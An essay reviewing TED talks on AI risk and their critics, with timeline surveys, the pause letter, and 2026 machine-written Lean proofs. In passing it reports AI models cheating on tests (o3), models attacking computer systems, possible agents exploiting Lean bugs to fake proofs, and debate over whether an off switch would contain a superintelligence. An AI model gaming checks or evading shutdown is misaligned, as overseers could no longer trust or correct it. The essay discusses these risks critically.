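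Tegmark had already allowed for a weaker standard in December 2023, when he said the law should require "quantitative safety bounds at least", like the figures drug companies must give for side effects. Dickson accepts that engineers can produce rough estimates of this kind. But a machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less safe than one that cannot make it.

### Machine-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

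Tegmark and Omohundro were right about how quickly AI would learn to prove things. In 2023 they suspected that machine learning was about to transform automated theorem proving, as it had other fields. In a 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported tests in which AI systems received a specification and had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs. On the easier task of proving that an existing program was correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

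AI agents later completed much larger proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed the first computer-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The following month, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents working under Axiom's staff wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

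These projects are strong evidence for the central step in Tegmark's method. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was leading a human effort to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled Anthropic's code and ran the standard checking tool. He also looked for cheating, because people had recently found bugs in Lean that might let an agent prove something false. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it found. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely. One person could therefore accept 13 million lines from an AI after reading very few of them, although he had to worry about bugs in the checker.

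Both teams followed proofs that people had already published, but this is a minor limitation. Anthropic reports that Claude has also proved many new results of its own, writing them in Lean as it worked.

The specification was easy to write in both cases. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's main mathematical library. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an AI tool safe for people. In 2024 Dickson agreed that AI would probably help prove theorems, but he thought the greatest difficulties were specifying harm and modelling the world. The proofs of 2026 don't reduce those difficulties.

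The proofs also don't show whether anyone can turn a large network's knowledge into verified code. Tegmark still called this "the ultimate interpretability challenge" in the September 2026 abstract of *Neural network interpretability*. The agents that proved Fermat's theorem ran on a neural network that no one had proved safe.

Verified software has better prospects in ordinary computer security, where Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting. By late 2025, Tegmark and his collaborators were working to formally verify the messaging app Signal. Even there, a proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. The Next Web notes that in July 2026 Claude found flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that expert reviewers had missed. Provable contracts would also rely on cryptography, so an AI good enough at mathematics to write their proofs may also be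 able to break an assumption behind those proofs.

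## TED speakers who saw a different danger, or less of one

Bostrom, Harris, Russell, Yudkowsky and Tegmark all thought machines might one day overpower people. In both periods, TED also invited speakers who considered this unlikely or worried more about something else.

### Booch: people can always pull the plug

Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, gave the most direct reply to Bostrom. In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch (2017) named Bostrom's book and called its argument fundamentally wrong. He was working on an AI for NASA's planned mission to Mars. A radio signal takes 13 minutes on average to get there, so a crew in trouble cannot wait for help from Houston, and the engineers wanted to put mission control inside the spacecraft. Booch said he needed something very like HAL 9000, the computer that kills crew members in the film *2001*, "but without the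 homicidal tendencies".

He was confident partly because engineers teach such systems instead of programming them. He argued that an AI that learned the law from legal texts would also learn the sense of mercy and justice in them, and that he would trust it at least as much as a well-trained person. He was right about the method, since companies now teach their models with examples and feedback. But a model can learn what people want without acting on it, as o3's cheating showed.

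Booch's better argument was that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL endangered the crew only because it controlled everything on the ship. A superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world, and nobody is building an AI that controls the tides or the weather. It would also have to compete with human economies for resources, and people could unplug it. This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes an intelligent system is already powerful.

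However, Booch's own project shows how people come to hand over control. NASA wanted an AI to run the ship because the people who normally would were too far away. The mission plan also had humanoid robots building facilities on Mars before any astronauts arrived, when nobody would be nearby to unplug them. Booch did not address Bostrom's reasons for doubting that an off switch would work. He also traced the danger to a machine's "insatiable thirst for information", whereas Bostrom traced it to a badly specified goal.

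### Tufekci and O'Neil: machines already decide about people

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci focused on machine intelligence already in use rather than on superintelligence. "Machine intelligence is here," she said in 2016, according to Amara's transcript of *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*. Companies were using software to decide whom to hire, and courts were using it to decide which convicts were likely to reoffend. Engineers can see whether a bridge has fallen down, but no comparable test shows whether a company has hired the right person.

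In Tufekci's main example, a company gives a machine-learning system the records of its best employees and tells it to find similar people. The system might learn to reject applicants who are likely to become depressed. A friend of Tufekci's had built software that could predict depression from social media posts months before the first symptoms. Nothing in the hiring system would be labeled "higher risk of depression", and the balance of men and women might look normal, so the company would never find out. Tufekci asked a manager at a very large company what safeguards it had against this. The manager said she did not want to hear another word about it and walked away.

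Tufekci added that machines make mistakes no person would make. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, then answered "Toronto" to a question about American cities. In May 2010, a feedback loop in automated selling on Wall Street wiped out a trillion dollars of value in 36 minutes. She said she did not want to think about what an error would mean in an autonomous weapon.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke at the same conference as Russell. In *The era of blind faith in big data must end*, O'Neil (2017) described algorithms as "opinions embedded in code", because somebody has to choose the data and decide what counts as success. New York City scored its teachers with a secret formula. When O'Neil requested it under freedom-of-information law, the city refused, and she later learned that nobody there had access to it. Another critic, Gary Rubenstein, found 665 teachers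 who had two scores, for instance for teaching two different grades, and plotted one score against the other. The two should have been similar for most teachers if the formula measured how well they taught, but the points were so scattered that O'Neil called the formula almost a random number generator. In Washington, DC, the school district fired Sarah Wysocki and 205 other teachers, although Wysocki's principal and her pupils' parents had recommended her highly.

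Both speakers also described a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. This is disturbing, but harder to interpret than either talk suggested, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. The program labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, 30 of them correctly, and 20 people in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 60% of its high-risk labels are correct, and it identifies 60% of the people who will reoffend. But among people who won't reoffend, it wrongly labels 40% of the first group (20 of 50) and only 10% of the second (8 of 80).

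Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters, which supports O'Neil's claim that the code contains an opinion. The crime figures may also be biased. O'Neil noted that black and white Americans smoke marijuana at the same rate, but black Americans are four or five times more likely to be arrested. She proposed an audit that would check the data, the definition of success, the errors and who suffers from them, and the long-term effects. Tufekci also wanted audits, but she thought some questions, such as what Facebook should show its users first, have no right answer for an auditor to find. She thought people must stay responsible for those decisions.

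O'Neil and Tufekci did not argue that Bostrom was wrong. The hiring systems they described have much the same fault as his hypothetical AI told to make people smile, because both optimize a measure that omits something people care about. Their evidence was better than his because their cases had already happened, but the harm those weaker systems caused is no reason to expect less harm from stronger ones.

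### Seven speakers in 2023

In *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, Greg Brockman (2023) had to defend OpenAI, the company that had started the rush. He told Anderson that its approach was to "let reality hit you in the face". He did not know how anyone could follow the alternative, which was to build something extremely powerful in secret, work out how to make it safe and hope for the best. Early releases, he argued, reveal faults while systems are still weak, and often the faults are unexpected. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3 to tip elections, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam. Brockman argued that waiting is also dangerous, because computers and algorithms keep improving. If nobody combines them for years, the first person to do so may produce a sudden jump that no one has prepared for. He proposed releasing systems in small steps while people,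 with help from AI, gave them better and better feedback.

Anderson replied that ChatGPT had made Google and Meta rush to catch up, so OpenAI's small steps may have left everybody with less time. Feedback also corrects only what people can see. Brockman himself gave the example of a parent who inspects only the floor of a child's room and may be teaching the child to stuff the toys in the closet.

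Gary Marcus feared AI systems that sound trustworthy but are not. According to a summary of the talk, *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI* described how ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real professor and made up a Washington Post article as evidence. An AI had also reported that Elon Musk died in a car crash in March 2018. Somebody did die in a Tesla that year, and Musk runs Tesla, but the system had stored statistics about words rather than facts about people. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an older approach that follows explicit rules and is good at facts and logic, though he did not know how to do it. Because companies' incentives might not favour trustworthy AI, he also called for an international agency, which *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* described as "global, neutral, non-profit". He wanted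 new systems to go through phased trials, as drugs do, and developers to make a case for their safety before releasing them to 100 million people. A year later he was pleased with progress at the UN and the Council of Europe.

In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, described very easy questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Told that five items of clothing dry in the sun in five hours, it answered that 30 would take 30 hours. It could not work out how to measure six litres with a six-litre jug, and it said that cycling over a bridge suspended above nails would probably cause a flat tyre. Choi thought GPT-4 failed because people rarely write down what everybody knows, so a system that learns by predicting text misses much of it. She applied this to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that kills people to turn them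 into paperclips. Ordering the AI not to kill humans would not be enough, she argued, because it might destroy all the trees, and the list of things to forbid never ends. She proposed teaching AI common sense and human norms directly, using smaller models and open data that anybody could inspect and correct. Anderson asked whether AI might gain common sense anyway, given how fast it was progressing, and she answered that nobody knew yet.

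In *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, Alexandr Wang (2023) warned that democracies could fall behind. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents worked at the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and he concluded from its history that the country quickest to use a new technology in war wins. He said that China led the United States in computer vision and was spending ten times as large a share of its military budget on military AI. The American armed forces threw away or lost track of most of the data their equipment collected, while technology companies avoided government work. Wang wanted both to change, which would also have benefited his own data company. To show what AI could do, he described how the company's software had assessed war damage across 2,000 square kilometres of Ukraine and identified more than 370,000 structures.

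In *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, Wang hoped that strong military AI would deter attacks, as nuclear weapons had, but conceded that it is unclear how one country's AI compares with another's. Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do. A government that wrongly believed its AI was superior might start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected much the same machines as Yudkowsky but was far more hopeful about them. He gave his talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* (Sutskever, 2023), on 17 October, the same day as Tegmark. He said the strange gaps in chatbots' abilities were temporary. He expected AGI to help build its own successors, and said a very powerful one might want to "go rogue", which OpenAI was doing research to prevent. He hoped everyone else would cooperate out of self-interest once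 they had experienced how powerful AI was. As signs of this, he said that leading companies had begun to work together through an industry forum, and that OpenAI had promised to help a rival that was far ahead and close to AGI instead of racing it. Wang is a counterexample, because he had seen how powerful AI was and wanted his country to go faster.

In *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Sasha Luccioni (2023), a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that future existential risks were a distraction from present harms. She had found that training BLOOM, an open language model, used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year and emitted 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Training GPT-3 emitted about 20 times as much. Facial recognition software had led to a woman who was eight months pregnant being falsely accused of carjacking, and image generators showed lawyers and chief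 executives as men almost every time. Luccioni wanted better ways to measure such harms, so that companies, lawmakers and users could choose better systems. She had helped build one tool that estimates a model's carbon emissions during training and another that reveals a model's stereotypes. She also said that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

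The computer scientist Andrew Ng was even more dismissive. In *AI isn’t the problem — it’s the solution*, Ng (2023) argued that the doomsayers were wrong and that the world needed more AI.

### From secret scores to chatbots

In 2016 and 2017, Tufekci and O'Neil were already describing unreliable systems that were in use, so the doubters did not simply move from "it is far away" to "it is here and unreliable". Booch thought it was too early to worry, but his main argument was that nobody would give a machine enough control, and that argument would apply at any date.

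The systems of 2016 each did one job for one institution. By 2023 anybody could use a single model for almost anything, including fraud and propaganda, and the proposed remedies had broadened accordingly, from an audit of one algorithm to Marcus's international agency. New York's teachers could not examine the formula used to judge them, whereas Choi could find GPT-4's mistakes by typing in a question, though outsiders still could not inspect the model's workings. Booch had dismissed the threat from a "lone wolf" because training an AI was far beyond one person's means, but Marcus pointed out that a criminal could now use a model that Meta had already trained and released.

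The later doubters also said more about extinction than Tufekci and O'Neil, who had left it out. Choi used Bostrom's paperclip example to explain why common sense mattered, and Marcus, who had endorsed the pause letter, thought people should worry about both near-term and long-term risks. Luccioni was closer to Booch, who had called worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction". But she went on to talk about wrongful imprisonment, where Booch had promised better healthcare and a journey to the stars.

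Some of the doubters shared a premise with the speakers they disagreed with. Tufekci compared machine learning to training a "puppy-machine-creature" that people do not really understand or control. Seven years later, Yudkowsky started from the same lack of understanding and concluded that everyone would die.

### Marcus's verdict and the systems of 2026

In April 2024, as the next TED conference opened, Marcus looked back at how the previous year's talks had held up. He thought the optimists had done badly. A newspaper review had found that Khan Academy's AI tutor made mistakes in basic maths, and GPT-4's pictures still garbled the alphabet. The Humane AI pin, a wearable assistant launched at TED2023, had received scathing reviews. Marcus thought Yudkowsky had done little better, because machines seemed no closer to having the means or the motive to wipe people out. He considered the "realists",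 Choi and himself, the best calibrated speakers.

Marcus was evaluating his own work, and a single year was a poor test of Yudkowsky's claims, since he had said that nobody could calculate when a superintelligence would arrive. By December 2026 some of the realists' claims also no longer held. Leading models now answer all three of Choi's questions correctly. In 2023 Brockman admitted that GPT-4 could add two 40-digit numbers but often failed if one of them had only 35 digits. Sutskever was right that such gaps were temporary. In 2026, language models wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

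Choi's doubts about scale have held up better than her examples. Companies made their models larger, but also trained them to reason and gave them tools, so progress since 2023 does not show that size alone would have been enough. Her observation that children acquire common sense without reading a trillion words is still a fair criticism. Sutskever himself later made a similar criticism in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

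Marcus was about half right on the technical side. Models still make up facts and sources, though much less often than in 2023. The Fermat project combined language models with a symbolic program, Lean, which checked the proof, and this was the kind of combination he had asked for. But the language models did the reasoning, which he had thought neural networks could not do reliably. His warning about a flood of misinformation is the hardest to assess because, as he said at TED, nobody had good measures of how much misinformation there was or how much of it came from language models.

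Models are still unreliable, but often in a different way from the one Choi described. The paperclip machine in her example killed people because it lacked a basic understanding of human values. Models have since gained much of that understanding, yet some still cheat on tests or attack real computer systems. This behavior is closer to Bostrom's worry about motivation than to a lack of common sense. Marcus's remark about means is also out of date, because a model that can break into other people's computers is more dangerous than GPT-4 was.

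Tufekci's claims may need the least correction of any doubter's. In her 2016 talk, which was too early for Marcus's list, she said that machines would fail in ways people did not expect and that their users would not really know what the machines had learned. Both claims are still true, even of systems that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

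## How soon: the dates given and how they have fared

None of the five speakers who warned TED about superintelligence committed to a year for its arrival. Bostrom and Tegmark reported other people's estimates, and Harris answered people who thought the danger was 50 or 100 years away. Yudkowsky gave his estimate in discoveries rather than years, and Russell gave no date for superintelligence at all.

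They had more to say about urgency, meaning how soon people must act, than about timelines, which estimate when the machine will arrive. Someone who expects a long wait can still want the work to start today.

| Speaker | When the machines will come | How long safety will take |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | Survey medians of 2040 or 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, but "nobody really knows" | No estimate, but people should solve as much as possible in advance |
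| Harris, 2016 | No date | "We have no idea" |
| Russell, 2017 | No date, but AI is progressing "a lot faster than we expected" | Machines will not learn "very quickly" to predict what everyone prefers |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | After zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer | Much more than six months |
| Tegmark, 2023 | Estimates for AGI have fallen from decades to a few years | Provably safe AI needs time and work |

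Yudkowsky's answer can't be converted into years. If zero further discoveries are needed, companies may only have to make existing designs larger, which could happen quickly. But nobody can schedule a discovery, so two more might take three years or thirty.

Tegmark also told his audience that some experts expected superintelligence only a few years after AGI. He again said that estimates had shortened sharply at a 2024 conference, according to Nextgov, but he has been careful about giving a date himself. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said the wait was "two, five or 10 years", depending on whom one asked, and called himself "very humble" about it.

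### Why a distant date is little comfort

According to TED's transcript, Harris complained that researchers who want to reassure people usually tell them that all this is a long way off. One researcher, whom Harris did not name but who was Andrew Ng, had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called this "a total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build a superintelligence safely. To make 50 years feel short, he showed the audience 50 years in months, then how few of those months had passed since the first iPhone and how many *The Simpsons* had been on television.

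Harris borrowed an analogy from Russell, who did not use it in his own TED talk the following year. Suppose people received a message from an alien civilisation saying, "We will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." Harris thought they would feel more urgency than they do about AI. The analogy shows why it would be foolish to do nothing for 49 years just because the date was far away. But it is imperfect, because the aliens are coming whatever people do, whereas people are building the AI and could decide to build it later.

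A shorter timeline can be safer than a longer one, because what matters is how the time until superintelligence compares with the time people need to learn how to make it safe. If superintelligence is 50 years away and safety takes 60, it arrives ten years too early. If it is 15 years away and safety takes 10, people have five years to spare.

Nobody knows how long the safety research will take (S), which is a reason to start early. Suppose S is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 60 years, and the time available (T) is 50 years. Researchers who start now will finish in time in two cases out of three. If they wait 30 years because the date seems distant, they will have only 20 years left and will finish in time in one case out of three.

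Still, Harris went too far in calling the date irrelevant. People are better off with a larger T, whatever S is. In the same example, if T were 20, even those who started at once would have only one chance in three. Early work may also achieve less per year. A safety researcher in 1980, for example, could have done very little about language models. The researchers Harris criticised were right that a long wait would help, but that did not mean nobody needed to begin.

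The same subtraction explains why Yudkowsky had so little interest in a six-month pause. If safety is ten years behind, the pause would still leave it nine and a half years behind. He expected people to get only one critical try, so he did not think they could make up the difference afterwards.

### The survey behind 2040 and 2050

Bostrom's dates came from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. It asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might put some people off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such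 a machine existing. They could pick any year up to 5000, or "never".

The questionnaire went to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group and 10% in the Greek group. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 in the AGI group, 2048 among the philosophers and theorists, and 2050 in the other two groups. Across all respondents, the medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

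Bostrom reported the medians accurately, but in Amara's transcript he describes the respondents as "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 of 170 respondents from the most-cited list fit that description. The AGI group supplied 72, and people who attend a conference on AGI are presumably more likely than most to think it achievable. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied 115 of the replies. The objection has limited force, because the most-cited authors gave 2050, which Bostrom also quoted.

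He also changed the question slightly. On stage he defined the machine as one that could do "almost any job", but the questionnaire required only "most human professions". A machine that could do 60% of professions would meet only the questionnaire's definition, so the survey's dates are probably too early for the machine he described to the audience.

People who thought the subject misguided may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected a later date, but three answers are too few to be sure. The medians also leave out anyone who chose "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, so the 90% median of 2075 is too early to represent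 the whole group.

Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out what experts believed, not to produce well-founded predictions. They warned that forecasts of AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and the median forecast in their own results was 27 years ahead.

Most of the experts whose dates Bostrom quoted expected machines to improve much more slowly after reaching the human level than his image of a train rushing through Humanville Station suggests. The median respondent to the questionnaire gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching that level, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. Bostrom left this result out of his talk.

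### How the wording changes the date

Later surveys reached many more researchers. The largest took place in October 2023, the month of Tegmark's talk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, 15% of those contacted. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

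The 2047 date is later than the 2040 in Bostrom's survey, but that doesn't show researchers had become more cautious, because "every task better and more cheaply" is a far harder test than "most professions at least as well". The fair comparison is with earlier rounds of the same survey, which gave 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The forecast moved only one year earlier between those rounds, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

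Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although occupations are made up of tasks and the two dates should have been about the same. The first round produced a similar gap, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 352 respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. People who got the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are. They may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question asked only what would be feasible.

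Even the way the question is asked affects the forecast. The 2023 survey asked some respondents for the year when the chance of machines that could do every task would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. It asked others for the chance by particular years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

Some surveys have tried to define the machine more exactly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with questions about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The most careful definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the 2026 answers of an expert panel called LEAP. This definition covers only mainly non-physical work, but the machine has to beat a professional who is better than 90% of their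 colleagues, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

| Survey | What the machines must do | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
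| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a top professional | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2050 in the last row is the central date if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median expert gives that an 80% chance. An expert who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%.

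The panel members are also forecasting a vote, since the question is whether more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. Readers discussing *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had presented answers to an earlier question of this type as ordinary probabilities. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report.

Tegmark's claim reflected the view of some people in the industry, who expected AGI within a few years. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, as a group, still expected machines that could do every task to be 24 years away. They gave only a 10% chance of such machines by 2027.

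### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Most forecasts have moved closer since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

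The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

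Two weeks later, Patel published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Bostrom had given 2040 in his 2015 TED talk as the earlier of two dates to show that the subject deserved attention, but by 2026 it was considered a late forecast.

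Some of this disagreement is about words. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. In the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks whether anyone will be able to score this forecast and compares it with LEAP's 2050 and a forecast by the AI Futures Project. That group predicts when AI will be able to take over the programming at an AI company, which one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects in 2028. Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel could both be right, because a machine that can do an AI company's programming may still be worse than a good lawyer at law.

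Definitions do not explain all of it, though, and people with shorter timelines have recently forecast more accurately. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, and Todd admits to the same mistake. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group of forecasters, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030. Their median forecast for tests of skill at AI research was mostly right.

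The researchers in the 2023 survey made a much larger error about mathematics. They expected AI to need 27 years to reach an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof made with AI settled one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, after three years. Since they were this wrong about mathematics, their dates for AGI were probably too late as well. But the last abilities that machines lack could take much longer than the ones they have gained, so a good record on tests does not guarantee a good forecast for AGI.

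Researchers seem to feel more urgency too. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

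### What can be scored

Russell gave no date for superintelligence, but he made the predictions that are easiest to check. He said machines could not yet read with understanding but would learn to, and that very soon afterwards they would have read everything people had ever written. Language models can now answer detailed questions about almost any document. They have not read everything, since many books and most private letters exist only on paper, but he was right about the direction and nearly right about the scale. He also thought a much better version of Apple's assistant Siri might be available "in a few years' time". ChatGPT appeared five and a half years later, which is slightly longer than "a few years" usually means.

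Bostrom's figures are harder to check. A forecast that gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 or 2050 will not be refuted if they arrive in 2031 or have still not arrived in 2060. The survey's date for a 10% chance, 2022, has passed without such a machine, as one would expect nine times out of ten. Bostrom's own view, that it could happen much later or sooner, is too broad to be proved wrong.

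Harris did not forecast a date either, but the people he argued with did. Anyone who said in 2016 that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, so no earlier than 2066, will be wrong by more than 35 years if Patel is right about 2030.

Yudkowsky's guess depends on a number of breakthroughs, but there is no agreed way to count them. Since his talk, companies have learned to train models to reason at length before they answer. One person might call this a breakthrough the size of the transformer, and another might call it a refinement of existing methods. Only a long run of undisputed breakthroughs without superintelligence would show that he was wrong.

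In its description of Tegmark's talk, TED calls it likely that "creepily superintelligent AI" will follow the current boom "within a few years". Three years later, no company has released a superintelligence. The prediction may not have failed yet, since a generous reader could stretch "a few years" to 2030.

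## What the speakers wanted done, and what has been tried

Bostrom, Harris and Russell wanted people to learn how to make AI safe before a superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky and Tegmark also wanted to delay its arrival.

| Speaker | Who must act | What must stop | What people must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | Researchers | Nothing | A solution to as much of the control problem as possible |
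| Harris, 2016 | Something like a Manhattan Project | An arms race, but not AI itself | Knowledge of how to make AI safe (he offered no design) |
| Russell, 2017 | AI researchers, with help from social scientists and philosophers | The practice of giving machines fixed objectives | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | An international coalition of governments | Large training runs everywhere | A system for tracking chips and monitoring data centres |
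| Tegmark, 2023 | AI companies and researchers | The race to superintelligence | AI tools that come with a proof of safety |

### Research or government action

The table seems to show a move from research to government action, and this is partly true. None of the speakers from 2015 to 2017 asked a government to ban anything. In 2016 Harris told his audience there was "no brake to pull", and in 2017 Russell dismissed the idea of stopping AI research. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban the largest projects, by force if necessary, and Tegmark wanted a pause in the race.

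But Harris had already asked for more than research. He wanted a successor to the Manhattan Project, which was a government programme, to work out how to build AI that served human interests and how to avoid an arms race, which is more a diplomatic problem than a technical one. Tegmark's main proposal at TED was still technical. The clearest change is that both 2023 speakers wanted a delay, which none of the earlier speakers had requested.

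Tegmark's technical plan also needed laws to support it. A week after the TED event, Tegmark (2023) asked US senators to make developers show that their systems were safe, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. Powerful general-purpose systems would need an independent audit and a licence before release. Nobody would get a licence to develop a superintelligence until there were adequate protections. Anyone who acquired a lot of computing hardware or carried out a large training run would have to register. He argued that weak regulation can hurt an industry too. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, he said, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years.

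These recommendations were weaker than the plan he had described on stage. They would have required developers to satisfy an auditor, but not to supply a machine-checked proof.

### The pause letter

Tegmark's best-known attempt to slow the race came before either 2023 talk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer, but the letter did not explain how to verify it. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared rules to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's notes cite two of the earlier speakers, Bostrom for *Superintelligence* and Russell for another book, in support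 of a measure that none of the earlier speakers had asked for at TED.

Fortune's Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder also lists Russell, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The total later reached 31,810. The request was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could continue their other research and keep selling systems they had already released.

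No pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark told Semafor's Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said many people were anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites, and his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He was delighted with the result, and pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

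A public letter can't be enforced, and this one did get people talking, even if it is convenient to say, once a request has failed, that one never expected it to succeed.

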